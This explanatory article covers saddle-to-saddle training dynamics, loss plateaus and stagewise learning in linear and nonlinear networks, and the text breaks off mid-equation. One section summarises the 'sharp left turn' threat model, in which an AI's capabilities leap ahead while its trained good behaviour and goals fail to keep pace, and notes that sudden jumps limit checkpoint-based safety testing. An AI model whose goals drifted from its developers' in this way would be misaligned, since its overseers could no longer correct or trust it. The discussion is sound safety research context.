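# Saddle-to-saddle dynamics and stagewise development in neural network training

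## Plateaus, saddle points and the question of a reasoning core

Saddle-to-saddle dynamics is a pattern in how some neural networks learn. Training adjusts a network's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, a little at a time to reduce its errors, which are summarized by a single number called the loss. In some networks the loss falls smoothly, but in others it stays nearly flat for a long stretch (a plateau), drops quickly, and goes flat again. Theorists can derive this stepwise pattern exactly for very simple networks, but it is far less clear how much of the derivation applies to the networks behind modern language models.

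Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a small network on a toy arithmetic problem. The network received sixteen numbers and had to output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The loss barely fell between steps 50 and 150 of training, then dropped sharply to its best value as accuracy rose sharply.

The training procedure, including the rule for updating the weights and the kind of data, did not change when the loss plunged. It is odd that a rule designed to reduce the loss barely did so for a hundred steps, then produced almost all of the reduction soon after. It is also odd that the plateau ended at all, since a network that has stopped improving might have finished learning.

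### Why training slows down near a saddle point

Gradient descent is the basic rule for adjusting weights. The gradient gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Theorists usually study gradient flow, the limit in which the steps become infinitely small, because the weights then move continuously and can be described by differential equations.

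The smallest network that shows a plateau has two weights in a row, a and b. It multiplies its input by a, then by b. Suppose the correct answer is the input times some positive number s. With inputs of average squared size 1, the loss is ½(s − ab)², and gradient flow gives:

da/dt = b(s − ab)
db/dt = a(s − ab)

Both speeds are zero when ab = s. The loss is also zero there, the lowest it can be, so this is a minimum. Both speeds are also zero at a = b = 0, where the network outputs zero and has learned nothing. This is a saddle point, because raising both weights a little lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it. The loss surface there is shaped like a mountain pass, which rises towards the peaks and falls towards the valleys.

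A network placed exactly on the saddle would stay there. Training is slow near the saddle because a changes at a rate proportional to b, and b at a rate proportional to a, so neither changes much while both are tiny. As they grow, they speed each other up, and training becomes fast. McClelland and Jenkins (1991), in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*, gave this explanation in words for a network that modelled how children learn. In their account, adjusting a connection low in the network has little effect on the output while the connections above it are weak, so the learning rule adjusts it only slightly.

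Networks usually begin training with small random weights, whose typical size is called the initialisation scale. A small scale puts the network close to the saddle at zero, where the signal that drives learning is weak. In a deep network, this signal shrinks further with every layer of small weights it passes through, as Rawal and DeWeese (2026) point out in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*.

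### Rank, singular values and a second saddle

The account so far explains one plateau. A loss curve can have several plateaus only if the network has more than one thing to learn.

The matrix, or table of numbers, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) maps two inputs, x and y, to the desired outputs 2x + y and x + 2y. It is the sum of two simpler matrices. One has (1.5, 1.5) for both rows and responds only to the sum of the inputs. The other has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) and responds only to their difference. Each of these components, or modes, has a strength called its singular value, which is 3 for the sum mode and 1 for the difference mode. The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values above zero, so the full matrix has rank two and each component has rank one.

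When a two-layer network with small initial weights learns this table, it starts near the saddle at zero. There, the weights that serve a component grow at a rate proportional to its strength, so the network learns the sum first. Before any learning, the squared errors in the four entries add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. Once the network has learned only the sum, each entry is wrong by 0.5 and the total is 1. The gradient is again zero at that point, but the loss would fall if the second component grew, so this is another saddle. The loss stays near 10, then near 1, and then reaches 0. This movement from one saddle to the next is called "saddle-to-saddle" dynamics.

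Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend the picture beyond such linear networks. They argue that a network learning this way adds one or a few units at each drop in the loss, where a unit may be a neuron or a larger building block, and that large random initial weights shorten or remove the plateaus. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs for linear networks and for two-layer networks on particular data, but describes the whole course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

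Not every plateau comes from a chain of saddles. *The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026) trained a network to fit data on the inside of the proton and found that, with small initial weights, the loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. Along this single plateau the network behaved as a linear model, and the drop came when its hidden layers began to saturate and the linear behavior ended. The loss curve alone would not have been enough to distinguish this from saddle-to-saddle learning.

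### Transformers and checkpoints

Gopalani and Hu's network was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or, in this case, numbers. At each position, an attention head scores that position and every earlier one, and gathers information from them according to the scores. The full set of scores is the head's attention map. Large transformers have many layers with many heads in each, but this one had a single layer with a single head.

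The small size helped because Gopalani and Hu knew what the finished attention map should look like, with each sum drawing only on its own two numbers. They could therefore measure how much of the total attention fell on the right positions. This share climbed gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, with much of the increase occurring while the loss was flat. During the same period, the network's outputs were poor and often repeated one token. To test whether attention was the bottleneck, the researchers multiplied the scores at the correct positions by ten from the start of training, and the network learned faster. When they cut those scores to a half or a fifth, the plateau grew longer. In this network, then, attention improved steadily during the plateau, and that improvement affected when the loss dropped.

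Measurements like these need checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. The developers of Pythia, a family of language models, released many of them, and *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used those of a 160-million-weight model. The model's loss on a fixed sample of text fell at every checkpoint examined, from 3.734 at step 1,000 to 2.677 at step 10,000. In the same period, its accuracy at choosing which of two names completes a sentence fell below chance and then recovered, so a smooth loss curve can hide changes in performance on a single task.

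Checkpoints don't show what happened between saves, and comparisons between models of different sizes leave even larger gaps. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei considers the objection that abilities which appear suddenly in larger models would appear smoothly if enough intermediate sizes were tested. Wei calls this reasonable in theory but replies that nobody has such finely spaced models. The objection is easier to settle within a single training run, because researchers can save checkpoints as often as storage allows.

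### Stages in children and in early networks

Psychologists argued about stages of development long before deep learning. In the balance-scale task, a child sees weights on both sides of a beam and says which side will go down. Younger children typically consider only the number of weights, while older ones also consider the distance from the middle. McClelland and Jenkins trained a network with twenty inputs, four hidden units and two outputs on such problems. On 85% of the tests, its answers fitted one of the four rules that psychologists use to describe children's answers, compared with about 90% for the children.

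From the 20th to the 40th round of training, the network kept answering by weight alone while its connections for distance slowly strengthened. At each of these two points, McClelland and Jenkins gave it extra training on problems in which weight and distance favored opposite answers, along with the correct answers. At round 20 this gradually made the network's answers random, but at round 40 a single pass through the problems moved it to the next rule.

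Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, repeated the simulations and tested whether the network had real stages. Their tests came from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of abrupt changes that follow from small continuous causes. They found no evidence of stage transitions, and concluded that networks of this kind could not reproduce the positive results that such tests give for children. Schapiro and McClelland replied in 2009, in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, with a modified network that had some randomness in its processing and kept adapting during the test. It produced the signs of a sudden transition found in children, though a few children changed more than the model did. The exchange is a warning for anyone reading curves from much larger networks, because a continuous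 process can produce the signs of a jump, and whether a test finds them may depend on details such as noise.

### Three senses of "sudden"

Part of the difficulty is that "sudden" can mean different things. A change in a network may take few training steps, or it may be short relative to the period before it, however many steps it takes. It may also look sudden on a logarithmic time axis, where steps 100 to 1,000 span the same distance as steps 10,000 to 100,000.

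The two-weight network shows how far apart these can be. If a and b start out equal, and u0 is their product at the start, then the product after time t is

u(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u0)

an S-shaped curve that *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) derives for each component of a linear network. Set s to 1 and the learning rate to 0.001, so that 1,000 steps make one unit of time, and count the rise as the stretch from 10% to 90% of the final value:

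| Starting size of each weight | Rise begins (step) | Rise ends (step) | Length of rise (steps) | Rise divided by wait | Width on a log axis (tenfold = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,200 | 3,400 | 2,200 | 1.83 | 0.45 |
| 0.001 | 5,800 | 8,000 | 2,200 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 0.000001 | 12,700 | 14,900 | 2,200 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The rise takes about 2,200 steps in every row, however close to the saddle training starts. Starting closer lengthens the plateau before the rise, and the longer the plateau, the more abrupt the same rise looks.

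Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, prove for one simple class of networks that training becomes a series of instantaneous jumps as the initialisation scale α shrinks towards zero. The result requires speeding up time by a factor of ln(1/α). Without this rescaling, the limit contains no jumps, because at any fixed time the network is still at zero. The jumps are "instantaneous" in the sense that the time they take becomes a vanishing fraction of the wait before them.

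In the table, the last two columns move together because the wait runs from the start of training. For later drops, they can differ. If a network plateaus at step 95,000, starts improving again at step 100,000 and finishes at step 110,000, the rise lasts twice as long as the wait, so it is not sudden in the second sense. Yet it looks abrupt on a logarithmic axis, where it takes up only 0.04 of a tenfold stretch. Logarithmic axes also stretch out early changes, so a skill that grows between steps 10 and 100 takes up as much space as one that grows between steps 10,000 and 100,000. These axes are common in this field. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, locate the boundaries between training stages by measuring change per unit of log time, and the best-known plots of sudden abilities in large models show computing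 effort on a logarithmic axis.

Each sense matters for a different purpose. Someone testing checkpoints cares how many steps the transition takes, because that determines whether any checkpoint will fall partway through it. Someone extrapolating from recent progress cares how long the preceding plateau lasts, because a long plateau shows no sign of what follows. The logarithmic sense matters mainly to forecasters who count training in powers of ten.

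A gradual change can look sudden when plotted against training steps if the weight updates happen to grow larger during it. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) tested for this in a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. It replotted the model's abrupt transition against the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point and the length of the path they had travelled, and the transition stayed abrupt on all three measures.

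The other check is whether a jump comes from the way a skill is measured. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a skill to clearing a one-metre hurdle. An athlete's jump height rises smoothly with practice, but the chance of clearing the bar goes from almost zero to almost certain in a short time. The same happens with tasks that require many correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right half the time completes ten steps in about one of every thousand attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds in 35% of attempts, and at 99% in 90%. The blog post does not conclude that such jumps are illusions, because for many real tasks nobody knows the steps in advance and people care about the whole task.

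### The reasoning core

Stagewise learning matters outside learning theory because of a disputed forecast about AI. Some writers on AI risk expect general reasoning to have a compact core, a single procedure that would serve most reasoning tasks, and expect an AI system to acquire it more or less all at once. Nate Soares, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a "sharp left turn". Soares argues that many different training situations teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, which draws learning towards them, while nothing comparably strong draws a system's goals towards those of its developers. Capabilities would leap ahead, and the good behaviour instilled by training would fail to keep up. The evidence offered for the leap is mainly an analogy with human evolution, and Soares does not say how many training steps it would take. Stagewise learning theory offers little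 evidence on whether a reasoning core exists. It is relevant to whether a network would acquire one all at once, because it describes when a network acquires a component abruptly, how large the component tends to be, and whether anything measurable changes beforehand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, warns that if a small amount of extra training can produce a new capability, tests on intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the finished model. How limited depends on what "sudden" means. A capability that took 2,200 steps to develop after a plateau of 12,700 would surprise anyone extrapolating from the plateau, but someone testing for it on checkpoints saved every 500 steps would still find it partly formed.

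## Linear networks: components learned one at a time

A linear network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, with no nonlinear function between them. Extra layers don't let it compute anything that a single matrix couldn't, but they do change how it learns, because the loss then depends on products of weights, which are enough to produce plateaus.

The two-weight network described above is the smallest example. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved the case with weight matrices. Their solution uses only the strength of each component of the task and the size of the starting weights to calculate when the network learns that component.

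### One equation per mode

Call the two tables W1 and W2. The network turns an input x into the hidden values W1x and then into the output W2W1x, and the loss is half the squared error. The derivation rests on two assumptions. One is that the inputs are whitened. Whitening rescales the inputs so that each has the same average squared size, 1, and no two of them are correlated. Everything that training can extract from the data then sits in a single matrix C, which records how strongly each output goes with each input. Gradient flow gives

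τ dW1/dt = W2ᵀ(C − W2W1)
τ dW2/dt = (C − W2W1)W1ᵀ

where τ is one over the learning rate and the raised T swaps rows and columns. The bracket is the error that remains. As in the two-weight network, each layer changes at a rate proportional to the remaining error times the other layer.

The matrix C splits into modes, just as the table with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) split into a sum mode and a difference mode. Each mode links a pattern across the inputs to a pattern across the outputs. For a given mode, let a be the weights from its input pattern to the hidden units, and b the weights from the hidden units to its output pattern. In these terms, the equations have a cooperative part, in which the a and b of one mode strengthen each other, and a competitive part, in which the a of one mode and the b of another push each other apart whenever the two modes use the same hidden units.

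The other assumption, which removes the competition, is that each mode starts with its own direction among the hidden units, at right angles to those of all the other modes. These weight settings form an invariant manifold, a set that gradient flow never leaves once it starts there, so the modes never interfere. Within this set, a and b reduce to two numbers for each mode, and every mode follows the two-weight equations on its own, with a changing at the rate b(s − ab)/τ and b at the rate a(s − ab)/τ.

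Multiplying the rate for a by a and the rate for b by b gives the same result, so a² and b² grow at the same rate and their difference never changes. If the weights start balanced, with a = b, they stay balanced. Now let u = ab be the strength that the network currently gives the mode. The product rule gives du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u)/τ, and with a = b the sum a² + b² is 2u, so

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

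In the mode equation, the speed of learning is proportional to how much of the mode the network has learned times how much remains. Early on, the mode grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, but it starts from almost nothing, so it stays too small to notice for a long time. Near the end, the remaining gap shrinks exponentially at the same rate. The result is the S-shaped curve from earlier, which also describes population growth in a limited habitat.

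To find how long this takes, put everything that depends on u on one side and integrate. The time to go from a starting strength u0 to a strength u is

t = (τ/2s) ln[ u(s − u0) / (u0(s − u)) ]

and setting u = s/2 gives the time to half strength, (τ/2s) ln((s − u0)/u0). The starting strength appears only inside a logarithm. For the rise from 10% to 90% of full strength it drops out altogether, which leaves (τ/2s) ln 81, or about 2.2τ/s. That is why the rise of the two-weight network took the same 2,200 steps from every start.

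### Two modes side by side

The table with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has a sum mode with s = 3 and a difference mode with s = 1, so the formula gives the whole course of its training. Take τ = 1. The sum mode always rises from 10% to 90% in 0.73 units of time, and the difference mode in 2.20. The waiting times depend on the starting strength:

| Starting strength u0 | Sum mode reaches half strength | Difference mode reaches half strength | Time from 90% of the sum mode to 10% of the difference mode |
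|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 2.30 | none, the rises overlap |
| 0.001 | 1.33 | 3.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.000001 | 2.49 | 6.91 | 2.96 |

Making the start a thousand times smaller delays the sum mode by 1.15 units and the difference mode by 3.45, three times as long. The gap between the modes widens, and this gap is the plateau between the two drops in the loss. In the bottom row, the total squared error starts at 10, falls, then stays between 1.02 and 0.96 from time 3 to time 5. In the top row, the difference mode starts to rise before the sum mode has finished, so the loss curve bends but never goes flat.

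The sum mode is learned first because, while both modes are tiny, they grow exponentially and the sum mode grows faster. By the time it has grown a thousandfold, the difference mode has grown only tenfold. The difference mode grows from the first step, and it would reach half strength at exactly the same time without the sum mode. The loss curve appears to pause when the sum mode has finished growing and the difference mode is still too small to visibly affect the loss.

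In a linear network with a single layer of weights trained on the same data, the strength v of each mode obeys τ dv/dt = s − v. Starting from zero, every mode reaches half its final strength at time 0.69τ, whatever the value of s, so there is no plateau and the modes are not learned in order. Adding a second layer produces both the plateaus and the ordering, even though it doesn't let the network compute any new functions.

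The gradient is zero whenever each mode is either fully learned or absent. Besides the saddles at squared errors of 10 and 1, the example therefore has a third at 9, where the network has learned only the difference mode. Training from small initial weights bypasses it. If the hidden layer is too narrow to hold every mode, training ends with the strongest ones that fit. With one hidden unit, the error in the table above would stop falling at 1.

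In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli tested these formulas on networks that break the assumptions. They trained linear networks from small random weights on 32 inputs, each with 1,000 output features. The modes rose along curves close to the predicted ones, but somewhat later because the modes competed. Networks with a tanh nonlinearity, which flattens large signals, gave similar curves on the same task. They warn that the agreement for tanh networks probably depends on the problem.

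### Broad categories before fine ones

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the mode equation to explain the old finding that children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animal and plant, before finer ones, such as bird and fish. The network is trained to output an item's properties when given the item. One of the paper's small datasets contains a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose.

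In a variant of that dataset, all four items can grow, the two animals can move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The strongest mode represents what all four items have in common and has a strength of √7, about 2.65. The animal–plant distinction has a strength of √3, about 1.73, and the distinctions between bird and fish and between tree and flower each have a strength of 1. With τ = 1 and a starting strength of 0.001, the network has half learned the shared mode at time 1.49, the animal–plant distinction at 2.15 and the two finer distinctions at 3.45.

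The network learns broad distinctions first because they account for more of the table. Saxe and colleagues proved this for datasets in which features pass down the branches of an evolutionary tree and occasionally mutate. In these datasets, distinctions nearer the root always have larger singular values. Breadth affects the order only through the strength of the modes, so when mid-level categories, such as birds and fish, are unusually different from one another, the distinctions between them become the strongest modes and the network learns them first.

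The theory also predicts temporary mistakes. In the example above, the correct value for whether a salmon can fly is 0. The common mode contributes 0.25 to the network's answer, since one item in four can fly, and the animal–plant mode adds another 0.25, since one animal in two can fly. Only the bird–fish mode, which contributes −0.5, corrects the error. If each mode finishes before the next one starts, the answer goes from 0 to 0.25, to 0.5, and back to 0. The overall error falls the whole time, even while this answer is getting worse. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe for a while that worms have bones, though nobody taught them that. They also proved that a network with a single layer of weights never makes mistakes of this kind.

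Strength also determines whether a network learns a category at all. Saxe and colleagues considered a category of Ko items that tend to share Kf features, hidden among No items and Nf features that are otherwise random. The network can pick out the category only if

(p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) × KoKf/√(NoNf)

is greater than 1, where p is the chance that an item in the category has one of its features and q is the background chance. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features is above the threshold, at about 1.26. One with 30 items and 30 features is below it, at 0.71, and the network never learns it.

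### Silent alignment

The derivation assumed that the modes start in separate directions among the hidden units. Random weights don't start that way, so the network must first align its directions with those in the data. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) analyzes this process exactly for a network with whitened inputs, random first-layer weights and zero second-layer weights. The initial scale ρ plays the role of u0.

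In their solution, training has two phases with different timescales. During the alignment phase, the directions of the network's map turn towards those of C in a time that does not depend on ρ. The loss stays near its initial value because the strengths are still close to zero. The directions can align this early because the term W2W1 in the equations is negligible when the weights are tiny. Each direction then grows exponentially at its own rate, so the ratio between two directions can become very large while both are still tiny. If C has strengths of 3 and 1 and τ = 1, the strong direction outgrows the weak one by a factor of about 55 in the first unit of time. If ρ is one in a million, the strong direction is still only about 0.0002 by then. Martin and colleagues call this silent alignment, a name they take from earlier work by Atanasov and others.

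The learning phase is slower, taking a time proportional to log(1/ρ). Martin and colleagues prove that, as ρ shrinks to zero, the network at time S·log(1/ρ) has fully learned every mode of C with a strength above 1/(2S) and has not learned the others at all. A mode of strength s therefore appears at time log(1/ρ)/(2s). For ρ equal to one in a million, this formula gives 2.30 and 6.91 for the two modes in the table, compared with half-strength times of 2.49 and 6.91 from the mode equation. The network stays at each saddle for a time of order log(1/ρ), then moves to the next in a time that does not grow as ρ shrinks. Martin and colleagues credit earlier versions of this theorem to Gidel, Varre and others. Their main addition concerns very large networks whose data have many modes of closely spaced strengths, where the separate jumps merge into a continuous front that moves from the strongest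 modes to the weakest.

In simulations with 500 inputs, the alignment curves for different values of ρ coincided when plotted against ordinary time, but the loss curves coincided only when time was divided by log(1/ρ). The directions can therefore be almost settled before the loss changes. Gopalani and Hu saw something similar in their small transformer, whose attention map improved during the plateau, although they measured this improvement and did not derive it.

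### Saddles of increasing rank

Martin and colleagues could follow the whole trajectory because two-layer networks with whitened inputs have an explicit solution. No such solution is known for deeper linear networks or other kinds of data. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) studied linear networks of any depth that start from ordinary random weights, which are neither balanced nor aligned. They conjecture that as the initialisation scale shrinks to zero, training passes close to a series of saddles at which the network's map has increasing rank, and ends at a minimum.

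According to the conjecture, training follows a greedy procedure. The network first behaves as if it had a single unit in each layer, and lowers the loss as far as such a narrow network can. If some error remains, the network is at a saddle of the full loss, because a second unit could lower the loss further. It then behaves as if it had two units in each layer, and so on until it fits the data. Jacot and colleagues found this pattern in a network with four layers of weights and 100 units per hidden layer, trained on a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 3. The loss had three plateaus, one for each saddle.

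They proved only the first transition between saddles. When the strongest mode at the start is unique, the network leaves the saddle at zero along a path that a network with one unit per layer could follow, then comes arbitrarily close to a saddle of rank one. With two or three layers of weights, this happens with probability 1. For deeper networks, they could guarantee only a probability of at least one half, because they could not rule out training getting stuck near zero.

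Two obstacles block the rest of the proof. Because the starting weights are random, training almost certainly leaves the first saddle along a typical direction. But earlier training determines the path by which the network reaches the second saddle, so it could arrive along a bad direction and not escape. Jacot and colleagues suggest that adding a little random noise near each saddle would remove this problem. The second obstacle arises only in networks with more than two layers of weights. In these, the loss near the second saddle curves upwards in some directions and is flat to a high degree in others, so the argument for the first saddle does not carry over.

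Li, Luo and Lyu reached similar conclusions about matrix factorisation, where gradient descent searches for a matrix written as a product of two or more others. A typical use is filling in the missing entries of a table, such as viewers' ratings of films. According to Jacot and colleagues, these results are almost equivalent to their own for two-layer networks, and Li, Luo and Lyu also proved only the first step.

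The table-filling problem shows why the order of learning matters. Many tables match the known entries, so the loss on those entries can't identify the right one. Jacot and colleagues trained networks on 20% of the entries of a 30-by-30 matrix of rank 1. Networks with small initial weights reached close to zero error on the hidden entries, because they learned a rank-1 solution before any of higher rank, and rank 1 was enough. Networks with large initial weights ended up with matrices of almost full rank, and their error on the hidden entries was about as high as if they had always predicted zero, or higher.

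### Modes of similar strength

How small the start must be for separate steps to appear depends on how different the strengths are. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, put this question precisely. They call learning incremental if there is a moment at which the stronger of two components has almost reached its final value while the weaker one has hardly begun, for instance 90% and 10%. They then calculated the largest starting strength at which such a moment exists, in a model where each coefficient σ is a weight raised to the power N and N stands for the depth. The coefficient obeys

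dσ/dt = σ^(2 − 2/N) (σ* − σ)

where σ* is its final value. At N = 2 this is the mode equation with a different unit of time. Gissin and colleagues proved that the singular values of a product of N matrices follow the same equation if the matrices start as equal multiples of the identity.

With the 90% and 10% criterion, the limit on the starting strength at depth two is about 0.007 for strengths of 3 and 1, which agrees with the table above. The limit falls steeply when the strengths are closer together. For 1.1 and 1, it is about 3.5 × 10⁻²¹, which means individual weights of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, smaller than anyone uses in practice. At depth three, the bounds that Gissin and colleagues proved put the limit for 1.1 and 1 between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴. This corresponds to individual weights between about 0.005 and 0.05, which is a realistic size.

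Depth matters so much because it changes how coefficients grow near zero. At depth two, a tiny coefficient grows exponentially, so the wait depends only on the logarithm of the starting strength, and a 10% difference in strength hardly separates two waits. At greater depth, the coefficient grows more slowly at first and the wait increases as a power of one over the starting strength, so the same 10% difference can produce a visible gap. Gissin and colleagues found that, to separate the waits clearly, the start must be exponentially small at depth two but only polynomially small at greater depth. For depth two, they proved a similar bound for gradient descent with finite steps.

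A single drop in the loss of a two-layer network can therefore come from several components, because components of similar strength rise together. The loss curve alone does not show whether a drop came from one component or several.

### Diagonal linear networks

A diagonal linear network is linear regression in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. The model is simple enough that Pesme and Flammarion could calculate every saddle that training visits and the time of every jump, in the limit where the initialisation scale goes to zero. Their result does not require whitened inputs, but it does assume that certain exact coincidences in the data do not occur.

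The calculation keeps a running total for each coefficient of how strongly the data have pushed it up or down since training began. In suitable units, the total always lies between −1 and 1. A coefficient can be positive only when its total is at 1 and negative only when its total is at −1, so it is zero whenever the total is strictly between these limits. The network stays at a saddle until the total of some unused coefficient reaches a limit. It then jumps to the best fit that these sign restrictions allow, and the totals start to move again. For simple data, the coefficients switch on one after another, each at a time of roughly one over its final size.

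When inputs are correlated, the network can first learn a coefficient with the wrong sign. Pesme and Flammarion work through a case with two inputs in which the correct coefficients are −0.2 and 2. Training starts at (0, 0) and first jumps to (0.2, 0), which gives the first input the wrong sign. This still helps somewhat because the first input is correlated with the second, which the network is not using yet. The next jump goes to (0, 1.6), where the network no longer uses the first input, and the last goes to (−0.2, 2). The first coefficient cannot go straight from 0.2 to −0.2 because it stays at zero while its running total moves from 1 to −1.

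In a diagonal linear network the loss falls at every jump, but the number of coefficients in use need not grow, so a step does not always add a component to those already in place. The next saddle also depends on all the earlier ones, because the running totals carry information from them. Pesme and Flammarion therefore reject the common belief that one can find the next saddle by following the direction in which the loss curves downwards most steeply. The greedy picture is a good guide only when the data are simple.

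Their theorem describes the limit of vanishing initialization but gives no rate at which real networks approach it. In their experiments, agreement with the theorem worsened after each saddle.

### What the linear models leave out

The most demanding assumption in the mode equation is that the inputs are whitened. Inputs in real data are correlated, and their correlations generally have different principal directions from the matrix C. Martin and colleagues note that no fixed list of strengths then determines the order of learning, which may depend on the path of training. The diagonal example, with its coefficient of the wrong sign, is a small case of this. The early alignment probably still occurs, because the input correlations hardly affect the equations while the weights are tiny, but Martin and colleagues have not proved it.

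Depth changes the timescales of learning as well as the separation of modes. The logarithmic wait applies to two-layer networks, and deeper ones can stay near the first saddle for much longer. Martin and colleagues also report that in simulations of deeper networks with a single output, alignment still came before growth, but the two no longer happened on separate timescales.

The theory assumes infinitely small steps and the exact gradient, while practical training uses finite steps and estimates the gradient from random batches of data. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that this randomness slows the learning of the modes without changing their order. Large steps, however, can make the weights oscillate.

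Almost all the results above use the squared error, which has a minimum at finite weights. Language models instead train on the cross-entropy loss, which measures how much probability the model gave to the correct next token. With this loss, the weights of a linear network can grow without limit, and Jacot and colleagues leave out that case.

Even for squared error, the results concern how a network fits its training data. Learning strong modes first helps with new data only if those modes reflect real structure. A network trained long enough on noisy data will also learn the noise, because noise has its own singular values.

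In a linear network with aligned modes, the data fix the components in advance, and each one grows independently of the others. Learning to tell animals from plants, for example, does not speed up learning to tell birds from fish. The mode equation therefore cannot describe a skill that becomes learnable only after the network has acquired another, as can happen in nonlinear networks.

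## Nonlinear networks and attention: units recruited a few at a time

A network with a nonlinear function between its layers no longer learns independent modes, because what one neuron learns can change what is left for the others to learn. Zhang and colleagues therefore count units instead of modes. A unit is a neuron in an ordinary layer, a kernel in a convolutional network (a small filter that slides across an image) or a head in an attention layer. Each unit has incoming weights u, which determine what it responds to, and outgoing weights v, which determine what it adds to the output. The effective width of a network is the smallest number of units that could compute its current function. In their account, this number rises at each drop in the loss.

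### Saddles inherited from narrower networks

Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has trained until its gradient is zero. One neuron is usually too few to fit the data, so some error remains. If we add a second neuron with all its weights at zero, the network's output and error stay the same, so the first neuron's gradient is still zero. The new neuron's gradient is also zero, because changing its outgoing weight has no effect while the neuron outputs zero, and changing its incoming weights has no effect while its outgoing weight is zero. The one-neuron solution is therefore a fixed point (a place where the gradient is zero) of the two-neuron network.

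The new neuron can also copy the old neuron's incoming weights and split its outgoing weight with it, so that an outgoing weight of 0.6 becomes, say, 0.4 and 0.2. Fukumizu and Amari described this construction and the silent one in 2000. Zhang and colleagues add two more. With the ReLU function, which passes positive signals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, the new neuron can be a rescaled copy of the old one. In a linear layer, it can be a mixture of all the existing neurons. In their simulations, training visited fixed points of the silent, rescaled and mixed kinds, but not those that require an exact copy.

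Repeating the construction shows that a layer of 50 neurons contains the fixed points of every narrower layer, and the theorem holds for networks of any depth. The theorem doesn't guarantee that these points are saddles, since some could be local minima where training would stop permanently. Earlier work proves that, in deep linear networks, the points with remaining error are saddles, and in other architectures they are saddles under mild conditions.

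### Why two equal neurons stay equal

The next ingredient is a route from one saddle to another. Take a network with two neurons and a single input x, whose output is v1σ(u1x) + v2σ(u2x), where σ is the nonlinear function. Let e be the correct answer minus the network's output. For squared error, gradient flow gives

dv1/dt = average of e·σ(u1x)
du1/dt = average of e·v1·σ′(u1x)·x

where σ′ is the slope of σ and the average runs over the training examples. The equations for v2 and u2 are the same with the subscripts changed. The error e belongs to the whole network, so it is the same in all four equations. If u1 = u2 and v1 = v2 at some moment, the two neurons change at identical rates, and the difference between them stays at zero from then on.

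If both neurons have u = 0.5 and v = 0.3, the network computes 0.6σ(0.5x), which one neuron could do alone. Training can change these values, but the two neurons' weights will stay equal. The settings with u1 = u2 and v1 = v2 therefore form an invariant manifold on which a network of width two has an effective width of one. Zhang and colleagues prove similar results for units with zero weights (which stay at zero if zero weights give zero output), for ReLU neurons with proportional weights, and for linear units that are linear combinations of one another. Each constraint reduces the effective width by one.

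At a saddle where one unit is active and the rest are silent, nudging a single silent unit moves the network off the manifold of effective width one but leaves it on the manifold of effective width two. Gradient flow keeps it there, so if it converges, it reaches a fixed point that a two-unit network could also reach. This point is typically another saddle of the full network, where nudging a third unit starts the next round.

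Random starting weights are never exactly on one of these manifolds, because every unit is slightly active and slightly different. A wide network can follow the path of a narrow one only if a few units or directions outgrow the others while all are still tiny. Zhang and colleagues identify two mechanisms that cause this.

### Directions that grow at different rates

The first mechanism occurs when a unit's response is linear in its incoming weights. It is the early alignment already described for linear networks, in which weights grow along the strongest mode at rate s1, along the next at rate s2, and so on. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the weights start at size ε, then by the time the part along the strongest mode has grown to about 1, the rest is of order ε^(1 − s2/s1). For ε = 10⁻⁶, s1 = 3 and s2 = 1, that is about 0.0001.

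By then all the neurons point in nearly the same direction, differing only in length and sign, so a linear layer acts as a single neuron. If several modes tie for the greatest strength, they grow together, and the effective width rises in one step by the number of tied modes. At the next saddle, the same argument applies to the input-output correlations that remain after the network has learned its first component.

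### Units that outrun the others

The second mechanism occurs when the response is quadratic in the incoming weights. A neuron that squares its signal adds v(u·x)² to the output. While the weights are tiny, v changes in proportion to the square of u, and u in proportion to u times v, so a neuron twice as large as another grows about four times as fast. The simplest equation of this kind is dv/dt = v², whose solution is

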